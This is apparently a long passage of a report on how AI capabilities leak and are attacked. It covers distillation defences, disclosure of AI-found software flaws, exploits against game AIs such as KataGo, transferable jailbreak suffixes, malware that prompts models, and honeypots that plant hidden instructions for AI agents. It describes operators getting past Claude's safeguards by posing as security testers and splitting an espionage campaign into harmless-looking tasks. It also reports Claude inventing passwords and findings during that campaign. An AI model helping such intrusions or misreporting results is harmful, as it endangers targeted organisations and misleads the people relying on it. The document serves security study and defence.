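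A realistic copier can also train its student with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues found that the gains from some defences vanish after this further training. The leading Chinese labs do a great deal of it, so a test that stops after imitation can overstate how much a defence would slow them down. OpenAI, however, found that its students still benefited from exact reasoning after light reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible if longer training gradually makes up for a poorer start, which is also how Lambert described the role of copied reasoning.

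### Marking answers to identify a copy

A watermark puts a statistical pattern into the teacher's writing that the owner can detect but readers do not notice. It is not meant to make the student worse. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step, then makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose a word from the favoured half.

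Someone with the key can count these words. Ordinary text of 1,000 words should contain about 500 from the favoured halves, usually within 16 or so. A count of 560 or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The pattern may be too weak to see in a single paragraph but clear in a large sample.

A student model that learns from watermarked text picks up the same slight preference. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), detecting the training with high confidence even when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. If the student's weights are open, anybody with the watermark key could run the test, which would give outsiders better evidence than the accusers' records of who used their models.

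A watermark does little harm to honest users, because it only affects the teacher model's choices between words that were almost equally good. For the same reason, it works less well on code and mathematics, which leave fewer free choices than prose and are among the skills that copiers most want.

Even a clear result would not prove deliberate copying, because a company could have trained on marked text that somebody else had posted on the web, as DeepSeek said happened with V3. To hide the mark, a copier can also have another model rewrite the answers first, and Zhipu already used Claude mainly to clean up text from elsewhere. The owner learns of the copying only after the copy exists, so it could use the finding to persuade a court or a government but could not take back the skills.

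### Finding and banning accounts

Companies can also try to stop copiers from getting answers at all. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American AI companies to look for unusual prompts, accounts and networks. They suggested watching for subscriptions used far more than expected for their price, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large firm.

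Acting only against suspected copiers affects fewer honest customers than altering everybody's answers. Most notice nothing, and only the few whom the company wrongly suspects are harmed. A start-up that opens an account and begins a big job the same day shows two of the agencies' three signs of copying. Jiang's view that no provider could tell a copier's request from a customer's is often true of a single request, but a large group of coordinated accounts is easier to recognise, as Anthropic found with DeepSeek's.

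Copiers have adapted to this as well. The agencies reported that Chinese companies spread their requests over many providers, buy access through a grey market of resellers, and switch automatically to another route when a company blocks one. A reseller's traffic mixes copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Moonshot passed its own users' requests to Claude, real people had written them, so nothing in the wording would have revealed a copier.

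For this reason the agencies also advised AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. A campaign that looks like ordinary use to each of five companies may be obvious when they combine their information. The drawback for customers is that the companies would have to share information about accounts that may turn out to be innocent.

Bans make a copying campaign more expensive but do not end it. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February, which shows that copiers can replace accounts on a large scale. Copiers lose more when a ban also makes the transcripts they have collected useless. It is hard to measure from outside how much bans slow them, because a fall in detected copying could mean that they have given up, moved to a rival's model, or become better at hiding.

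### Subtly worse answers for suspects

The agencies' most contentious advice is for companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, so that the copiers gain less. Some companies may already use this kind of deception. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the API silently added descriptions of invented tools to some sessions. A model trained on records of those sessions would presumably have learned to use tools that do not exist.

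Altering answers only for suspected copiers avoids most of the harm to honest users that Jiang measured, provided the company suspects the right people. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a copier, and a classifier catches all of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About half of the flagged requests would then come from honest customers. Customers who are blocked can complain, but those who receive slightly faulty code may build it into a product without knowing.

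The alterations also have to fool the copiers. The agencies reported that, to detect such countermeasures, Chinese companies run sophisticated checks on the quality of what they collect. Choraria, Savani, Varshney and their co-authors (2026) pointed out that earlier work on spoiling reasoning traces had overlooked whether a copier could notice the changes. An alteration that gets past a laboratory's checks will also get past an ordinary customer. If the alteration is obvious, the copier throws the answer away and loses only the price of the request.

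Altering answers would also harm some people who never dealt with the American company. If Anthropic had altered the answers Moonshot passed on from Claude, the errors would have reached Moonshot's unsuspecting customers.

A company that reserves the right to give some customers wrong answers on purpose damages trust even where it alters no answers. Customers put up with a model's mistakes because they assume the company is trying to prevent them. Under such a policy, a customer who gets a strange result cannot tell whether it is an accident.

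Anthropic faced a version of this problem in June 2026 with a different safeguard. It launched Claude Fable 5 with invisible restrictions on requests about developing frontier language models, then apologised within days and made them visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that customers can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust. It had chosen invisible ones because it could target them more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. But it called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said customers should be able to see which safeguards were in place, and why.

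A company could treat suspected copiers the way Anthropic treated flagged requests in June, when it openly passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The copiers would learn that they had been caught and could start looking for a way around the defence. But they would be copying a weaker model, and honest customers would know which model had answered them.

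## What do an AI's published results give away?

A company can turn away suspicious customers or switch them to a weaker model, but it has less control over who sees an AI's finished work. When an AI finds a flaw in a popular program, the developers fix it and send the patch to everybody, including people who want to break into machines that don't have it yet.

### Why a patch points to the flaw

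A patch reveals roughly where a flaw was because it changes that part of the program. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, the change is public as soon as the developers adopt it. Companies that build the code into their own products then need time to pass the patch on, and users need time to install it. Until they do, attackers can use the patch to help them find the flaw and attack users who haven't installed it.

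Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, called a patch "a roadmap to the bug". They tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations. Given a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system, the model selected 40 as exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit that combined several flaws took under a day and cost less than $2,000, whereas a skilled researcher used to need days or weeks for each flaw.

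The flaws dated from 2024 and 2025, so the model's training data may have covered some of them, and in a few cases the model referred to published accounts. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this explained the results, because the model wrote similarly sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

Whether a defender's discovery makes people safer depends on how many install the patch and how likely attackers were to find the flaw anyway. Suppose attackers would use every patch to attack machines that lack it, and had a 6% chance of finding the flaw themselves within a year, close to the median that Ablon and Bogart measured for one private collection of flaws. A patch would then, on average, reduce the number of exposed machines that year only if more than 94% of users installed it promptly. If the chance were 50%, the patch would help if more than half of users installed it promptly.

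This calculation makes patching look worse than it is, because attackers use only some patches and an unfixed flaw stays dangerous after the first year. The case for fixing a flaw also gets stronger as AI makes the flaw easier for other people to find.

### What Anthropic disclosed and what it withheld

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company withheld their details. It described a few that developers had fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let outsiders crash a machine. Another was a 17-year-old flaw in the related system FreeBSD that let strangers on the internet take full control of some servers.

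For some of the other flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash or find a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic publishes a report on a flaw, readers can compute the report's hash and confirm that the company already had the report in April. Until then, a hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the documents behind the hashes could even be empty.

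Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first weeks of a programme in which about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to check their own software. They found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model considered serious. At first they had to keep their findings within the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that Anthropic later let them inform other security teams, regulators and the press if they followed the usual disclosure rules.

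Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software for flaws. By 2 November 2026, they had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed that 94% were real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the projects' maintainers and knew of patches for 629. The other 4,458 were either unpatched or had patches Anthropic didn't know about.

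Anthropic lists the software flaws it finds in a public ledger, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains what each entry reveals. An entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once it has told the maintainers, and the project's name and the type of flaw only after the deadline for a patch has passed. An attacker who reads the ledger learns that thousands of flaws exist, but not where to look for them.

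Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the ledger about five months after the announcement and found that it showed only 202 patched flaws, while Anthropic's summary counted 421. Garrity also found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He expected more such cases because Anthropic had reported less than a tenth of its findings, and other people would find some of the rest before it reported them.

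### Shorter deadlines

The software industry conventionally publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* announced shorter periods for flaws reported from January 2027.

| | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
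| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait after a patch before publishing full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic explained that the old deadlines were based on the assumption that two people would rarely find the same flaw, and that AI had made this assumption false. It reported that rediscovery was becoming more common but gave no figure. There is little public evidence on this. It includes Garrity's 18 cases, which don't show whether the other finders used AI.

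Shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In May, some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. If a maintainer misses a 30-day deadline and the flaw is published, attackers learn about it before a patch exists. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows another 14 days for maintainers who are making progress, and longer for unusually difficult repairs. Anthropic had not strictly enforced the old 90-day deadline either. In November, some serious flaws were still unpublished after 90 days, and the company gave their maintainers 30 more days.

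After a flaw is patched, Anthropic waits before publishing its full explanation. This only partly protects users who have not updated, because patches to open-source software are already public. The delay mainly hinders attackers who cannot work out the flaw from the patch, and there will be fewer of them as AI models improve.

### Finding the same flaws with smaller models

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, the security company AISLE tested whether cheaper models could find the flaws Anthropic had described. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that all eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

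Fort, AISLE's founder, gave the models the function (a short, self-contained part of the program) that contained the flaw, so they did not have to search for it. He also told them that the function's data came from the network. The OpenBSD flaw was subtler, and only one model fully explained it, although the test again supplied the relevant code and a hint about what to consider.

After a reader's challenge, Fort also showed each model the patched FreeBSD code three times. The table covers the six models that completed all the tests.

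| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the patched code as safe | Fort's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

In 12 of the 18 attempts on the patched code, the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. A model that flags all code as dangerous will pass a test in which the code is always dangerous. Fort thought the wording of the questions had probably encouraged the models to find something. He accepted that such models would send maintainers more false reports than they could handle unless other software checked the models' work.

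Most of the help in finding a flaw comes from being told where to look, because a large program has thousands of functions and nearly all of them are sound. If a model wrongly flagged one sound function in ten, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a program with 10,000 functions. A searcher would have to check every flagged function to be sure of finding one real flaw, while someone who already knew the right function would have to check only that one.

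Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD about 1,000 times, at a total cost of a little under $20,000. The successful attempt cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which attempt would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a somewhat harder test. For each flaw, its researchers chose a file and gave all of it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which each divided it into sections and had three attempts. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, an encryption library, every time. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither fully identified the flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

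Semgrep, which makes tools for checking code, got worse results in *Needles and haystacks*. No model found the flaw when given the whole file. The models came closer when given just the faulty function, but they identified the flaw reliably only when they also had a precise description of how it worked. Semgrep argued that AISLE had given its models this kind of help, and had in effect located the flaw for them.

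Fort himself wrote that the results were an upper limit on what the models could do in a fully automatic search, and that he had not tested whether they could find the flaws and build exploits unaided. But he argued that a well-designed system could narrow the search for a cheap model. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, reports that a simple scanner using similarly small models repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. The scanner also found new flaws in FreeBSD that the maintainers confirmed. AISLE reported possible flaws in OpenBSD too, but the follow-up is better evidence that small models can find the easier of the two original flaws, the one in FreeBSD.

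AISLE and Vidoc both sell systems that use other companies' models to find flaws, so they benefit if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. Their experiments still show that attackers don't need a frontier model to recognise some serious flaws once a patch or report has pointed them to the right code. The experiments are much weaker evidence that small models can match Mythos Preview at finding flaws across a whole operating system. They covered only flaws that Anthropic chose to describe, and nobody outside the company can try to reproduce the ones it withheld.

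### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills, finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit writing. On the combined tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

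In one test, Carlini and colleagues gave two models flaws in Firefox that the developers had already patched. Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing, so organisations were also searching much harder. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version using Opus 4.6, but this comparison doesn't control for effort either.

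The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, and the developers confirmed one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Garrity's check of the ledger gives some reason to doubt the better judgement. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

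If Epoch AI is right, a patch published in the spring of 2026 showed many people where a flaw was, but far fewer had a model that could turn that information into an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Mythos Preview's skill at building complete attacks had worried them most. As this skill spreads, these patches will become more useful to attackers, because some machines never receive them.

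### What o1 revealed to other labs

An announcement can help rivals even when it contains no technical detail. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and by the end of the year DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had all released previews of reasoning models. These companies could have drawn on the announcement, on earlier research and on o1's outputs.

Other labs learned from OpenAI's announcement that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length worked, and that more computing power would improve the results further. A lab with limited resources could then commit to one expensive kind of training instead of spreading its effort over several. But OpenAI did not explain how it scored the model's attempts, which problems it used, or how it kept the training stable.

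Published research supplied some of these missing parts. Seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had described the reinforcement learning method that it later used to train R1. DeepSeek also tried two other published ideas, grading each step of the reasoning and searching through many branching lines of thought, but reported in its first paper on R1 that neither had worked well enough. If o1 had revealed OpenAI's method, DeepSeek would probably have had less need to try them.

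OpenAI showed what good reasoning looked like by publishing a few complete examples in which o1 checked its work and changed its approach. Observers could imitate these habits but could not see how training had produced them. DeepSeek later showed with R1-Zero that a model could develop such habits without imitation.

Nobody can say how much longer the other labs would have needed without o1. They released their previews so soon after it that they probably already had most of the necessary methods, and some may have been working on similar models. DeepSeek revealed far more with R1 than OpenAI had with o1, because it published the model's weights and described how it had trained them.

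The announcement of Mythos Preview also contained useful information for rivals. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to write exploits, and Carlini and colleagues attributed the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Other AI companies were already trying to improve all three, so they could expect similar skills without discovering a special method. Attackers learned that even old, heavily tested software contained serious flaws, and roughly how much it cost to find them.

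### Results that reveal little about the method

Publishing a security flaw is dangerous because an attacker can use it without knowing how anyone found it. A finished mathematical result is usually harmless and can reveal very little about the capability behind it.

Among published results, a single recovered number reveals the least about the method used to find it. Anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but the two factors don't show whether the solver tried one small number after another or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which immediately gives the factors 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. Likewise, someone who publishes the factors of one of the much larger numbers used in some kinds of encryption shows that a method works on numbers of that size, and perhaps how fast it is, without revealing the method.

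A published proof lets mathematicians follow an AI model's argument and reuse its ideas. They also learn that the statement is true, so they can stop looking for counterexamples and may find a different proof sooner. But a polished proof doesn't show the failed attempts behind it or the training that enabled the model to write it. A rival trying to reproduce that ability would learn much less from one proof than from a large collection of the model's ordinary answers.

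## Can opponents beat an AI agent by studying its behaviour?

An agent that acts repeatedly in front of opponents shows them how it responds to many situations, whereas a published proof shows one finished piece of work. Opponents less skilled than the agent can still beat it if they find one mistake it makes reliably and steer it into that mistake every time. Games give the clearest evidence of how often this works, because each game has a winner and researchers know what the opponents could see.

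### A poker program that changed overnight

In January 2017, four professional poker players played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. The game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has hidden cards and can bet almost any amount. The professionals could study Libratus only through the hands they played.

Libratus had a plausible weakness for its opponents to find. The game has too many possible situations for a computer to work through. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) explains that Libratus therefore prepared its early play for a limited set of bet sizes and treated any other bet as the nearest one. This does little harm when a $101 bet counts as $100. But the best reply to $150 probably differs a good deal from the best reply to $100 or $200, so an opponent who found a wide gap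 between prepared sizes could keep betting in the middle of it.

Brown and Sandholm used this probing to find and fill gaps in Libratus's strategy. Each day, their software looked for bet sizes that the professionals used often and that were far from any size Libratus had prepared for. Overnight it calculated responses to some of them, and by morning it added the ones it had finished to the strategy.

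Libratus mostly kept to a balanced strategy instead of looking for the professionals' bad habits, because a player who departs from that strategy to exploit someone becomes exploitable too. A player using a balanced strategy chooses partly at random, so an opponent who knows how often the player bluffs still cannot tell whether a particular bet is a bluff. In tests against an older program, Libratus seemed to do better when it never made choices it had given a low probability. But this also made it more predictable, so Brown and Sandholm kept those choices in the later betting rounds.

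Libratus beat all four professionals, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,600 over the match. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Nobody played the same match without the overnight repairs, so their contribution is unknown. Libratus also protected itself in later rounds by calculating a fresh response to each unusual bet during the hand. In a small version of poker, this method reduced what a perfect opponent could win from 1.465 big blinds per hand to 0.119.

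### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It learned by playing against itself for ten months, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. OpenAI knew that an earlier bot, which played one against one, could lose to clever strategies. OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five for four days to find out whether it had the same weakness.

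*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned, the program won 99.0%.

Humans first beat OpenAI's Dota 2 program after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Only 29 teams won, but one of them won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, that team avoided large fights, attacked different parts of the map and made its characters invisible, which the program handled badly. Other players used Reddit and Discord to share weaknesses they had found. OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a strategy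 that worked once kept working.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats ordinary game bots. The results support him, since most of the players who beat the program held the game's highest rank. But the public had only four days and had to look for weaknesses by hand, so the experiment could not show what someone with a copy of the program and a lot of computing power might find.

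### What unlimited access revealed about KataGo

Wang and colleagues had that kind of access to KataGo, a Go program, and trained an otherwise weak opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games.

Before finding the circular trap, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that tricked KataGo into ending games early, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. Finding this trick took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it worked only when KataGo played with little or no search, hardly looking ahead before moving. Wang and colleagues then added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games. They found the circular trap by repeating the training against the repaired program.

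The opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched further ahead, examining ten million positions per move. That much searching takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it lost the ring of stones.

People could use the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it from records of the trained opponent's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. He also beat a KataGo-based program that started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

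Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in a different way in July 2026. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already done so. Shin took two extra stones himself, as Cheon (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, and seems to have won by playing Go well.

The table compares what the opponents of these programs had to work with.

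| Program | What its opponents had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Their own hands over 20 days, against a program that changed overnight | All four professionals lost |
| OpenAI Five | Four days of public games against a program that never changed | Humans won 0.6% of games, and one team won ten in a row |
| KataGo, against a trained opponent | Unlimited play and the network's output for any position | The opponent won over 97% |
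| KataGo, against Pelrine | Records of the trained opponent's games | Pelrine won 14 of 15 |
| Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs | An opponent trained only against KataGo | The opponent won 6.1% and 3.5% |

The table cannot isolate the effect of access because the games and training methods differ. The Go results allow a closer comparison. The trained opponent relied on its rivals moving like KataGo, and it rarely beat programs that moved differently. Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the trap and could adjust, also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the trap against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. Keeping a program private may therefore not protect it from a weakness found in a public one.

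### Repairing KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began repairing the program in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its ongoing self-play training games from positions in which the trap was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the same version, even when KataGo examined far more positions per move. The retrained opponent still used a ring of stones, but in a slightly different way.

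Wu, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, explained that the repair was slow because the program had improved most at recognising the danger a few moves before the capture. An opponent could still set the trap earlier. The program would need further rounds of training to learn, step by step, which earlier moves led to the danger.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two more ambitious ones. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They then trained new attackers against each program. KataGo is already better than any human when it examines 64 positions per move, so it plays above human level at every setting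 in the table.

| Repaired program | New attacker's win rate | Positions the program examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with practice positions | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more practice positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a newcomer | 81% | 512 |
| New program with a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

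The attacker that won 91% used only 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and the newcomer used less than 5%. The 91% attacker also used a new trick that involved no ring, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not legally recapture.

All of the repaired programs were harder to beat than the original, and the newcomer's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any attack that had stopped changing also took few resources. But each repair covered the attacks in the training data and few of their variants. In a comment on *Beyond the board*, an online discussion of this research, Wu said that the number of possible ring-shaped fights is enormous, and an attacker has no reason to look for a second kind once it has found one that works.

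Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play caused the weakness, because a program that only plays opponents with its own blind spots never has to correct them. They also noted that defenders might benefit from changing the program while an attacker is still learning. All of their attackers trained against a frozen program. Libratus was not frozen while its opponents studied it, but it faced four people rather than a program that could play without rest.

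### Attacks found on a copy

An attacker who cannot query a system freely may be able to build a rough copy and practise on that. The copy can be much worse at the task than the original as long as it makes similar mistakes, and models that learned the same task from similar data often do. The attacker can examine the copy's internal calculations to find small changes to an input that alter its answer, then try the changed inputs on the original. The original's owner sees only the requests used to build the copy and the final attempt.

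Papernot and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017) that attackers can fool a model by studying its outputs. They sent images to MetaMind's online service, recorded the labels it returned, and trained their own model on them. They then altered images so that their model misread them but a person would not. MetaMind's model misread 84% of these images. Similar attacks succeeded 96% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon and 89% against one hosted by Google. The researchers knew nothing about the internal design of any of the three models.

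Chatbots are harder targets because an attacker wants a particular kind of answer, not just any mistake. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) searched for text that made small open-weight models comply with harmful requests. The same text usually worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. They suggested that it worked better on GPT-3.5 because their open-weight models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, anyone who distils a model by training another on its outputs may also produce a model useful for developing attacks on the original.

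Other evidence suggests that a copy has to be very close. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would make models accept harmful requests. An image that worked on one model almost never worked on another unless the two were nearly identical, such as two versions from the same training run.

These experiments used models that are at least two years old, and the filters around a commercial model may stop an attack that works on a copy. The risk is probably greatest for companies that build products on open-weight models, since an attacker can download the same model and practise on it.

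### What defenders saw of an AI-run operation

When attackers use AI agents, defenders are the ones observing the agents. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded against a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

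Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the practical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a system, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and they divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless.

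Four features of the operation stood out.

- **Speed.** At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human operator could do.
- **Ordinary tools.** The group relied mostly on free programs that security testers use, and wrote its own code mainly to connect them to Claude.
- **Invented results.** Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check everything.
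- **Notes.** Claude automatically recorded the machines, passwords and data it had found, so that another operator could take over. Anthropic thought the group had passed some of its access to other teams.

Anthropic could read the conversations, but a victim's logs might show a burst of connections from familiar testing tools and some failed logins, not the notes or the false claims. Speed alone would not have revealed that the group was using AI, because attackers have scanned networks with automatic tools for decades. A better clue for the victim would be a rapid series of varied steps, each depending on the result of the last.

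The report is also less useful to other defenders than a typical account of a spying campaign. It includes no network addresses or file fingerprints to search for, though these might not have distinguished the group anyway, because its tools were common. Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities, banned the accounts and used the case to improve its own detection. Each small task had looked legitimate, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the operators.

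### Malware that carries its own instructions

Some malicious programs, once running on a victim's computer, get an AI model to write part of the attack code. Security software that looks for known harmful code may find none in such a program, because the code does not exist until the program runs. But the program has to contain or fetch the instructions for the model and an access key for the model's API.

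In September 2025 SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described in *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* how it had searched for programs containing prompts and API keys. It found MalTerminal, a program that asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely. MalTerminal relied on an interface that OpenAI had begun to retire in November 2023, so the program probably dates from before then. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

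Attackers have used LameHug, malware that Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported in July 2025 and linked to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. It sent requests to a Qwen model hosted by the company Hugging Face, and it carried 284 access keys, presumably so that it would keep running if some stopped working. Analysts could see from its written instructions to the model what its makers wanted from each infected machine, such as a list of its hardware and copies of office documents.

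Unlike ordinary code, an API key belongs to an account. This helps defenders because the AI company can disable the key everywhere at once and look up what else the account requested. But searching for keys alone produces many false alarms, because careless programmers often leave them in harmless software. The instructions to the AI model are better evidence of intent.

Google reported a more ambitious case in November 2025. A program it called PROMPTFLUX prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that security software would not recognise it. Google judged the program to be experimental and disabled the accounts behind it. The program was meant to automate the rebuilding that Russian operators had made routine by 2026, but Google could stop it because it depended on Gemini.

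### Decoys for AI agents

A honeypot is a computer that looks vulnerable but exists only to attract attackers, so that its owner can watch them. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research set one up and hid instructions in the text it showed to visitors. An ordinary attack script would ignore these instructions, and a person would probably notice something odd, but an agent based on a language model might follow them. They also measured response times, because a model usually replies faster than a person can type.

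Over about three months, the server recorded roughly eight million attempts, of which eight looked like the work of AI agents. That count was a minimum, because an agent that ignored the instructions would have looked like a script or a person. It is also a poor guide to late 2026, when agents are far more common.

A decoy can also disrupt an agent. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a system that offers fake services to an intruder and plants misleading text in their responses. The paper reports that the system stopped more than 95% of the automated attacks tested. The researchers ran these attacks themselves, using agents and models available in 2024, so the agents had no defences designed for this trick. Tseng's results for Go are a reason to expect the decoy to work less often once attackers know about it and adjust.

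### Which signs are likely to last

Signs that come from an agent's mistakes will probably fade first. Invented passwords were a nuisance to the operators in 2025, so they want models that make fewer such errors, as do honest customers. Agents will probably also become less likely to obey instructions hidden in a web page or file. AI companies train their models to resist such instructions to protect ordinary users, which also makes hidden instructions less effective as bait for malicious agents.

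Speed will remain a useful sign of an attack for longer, because an attacker who slows an agent down to a human pace loses much of the benefit of using it. But speed will distinguish attackers less well as companies run more agents of their own, which also work quickly and at night. Defenders will then need to know which agents belong on a network and what each is supposed to do.

An AI company sees an attacker's requests for as long as the attacker rents its model. An attacker who runs an open-weight model instead has no access key that anyone can revoke, but has to use a somewhat weaker agent.

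The most durable sign of an intruder may be contact with something no legitimate user has a reason to touch, such as a fake password or an account that belongs to nobody. This works whether the intruder is a person, a script or an agent, and it does not depend on the agent being gullible. A more capable agent may get better at recognising decoys, but it has to examine a system to learn what is real, and the defender chooses what it finds there.

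## Should strong AI capabilities be held back?

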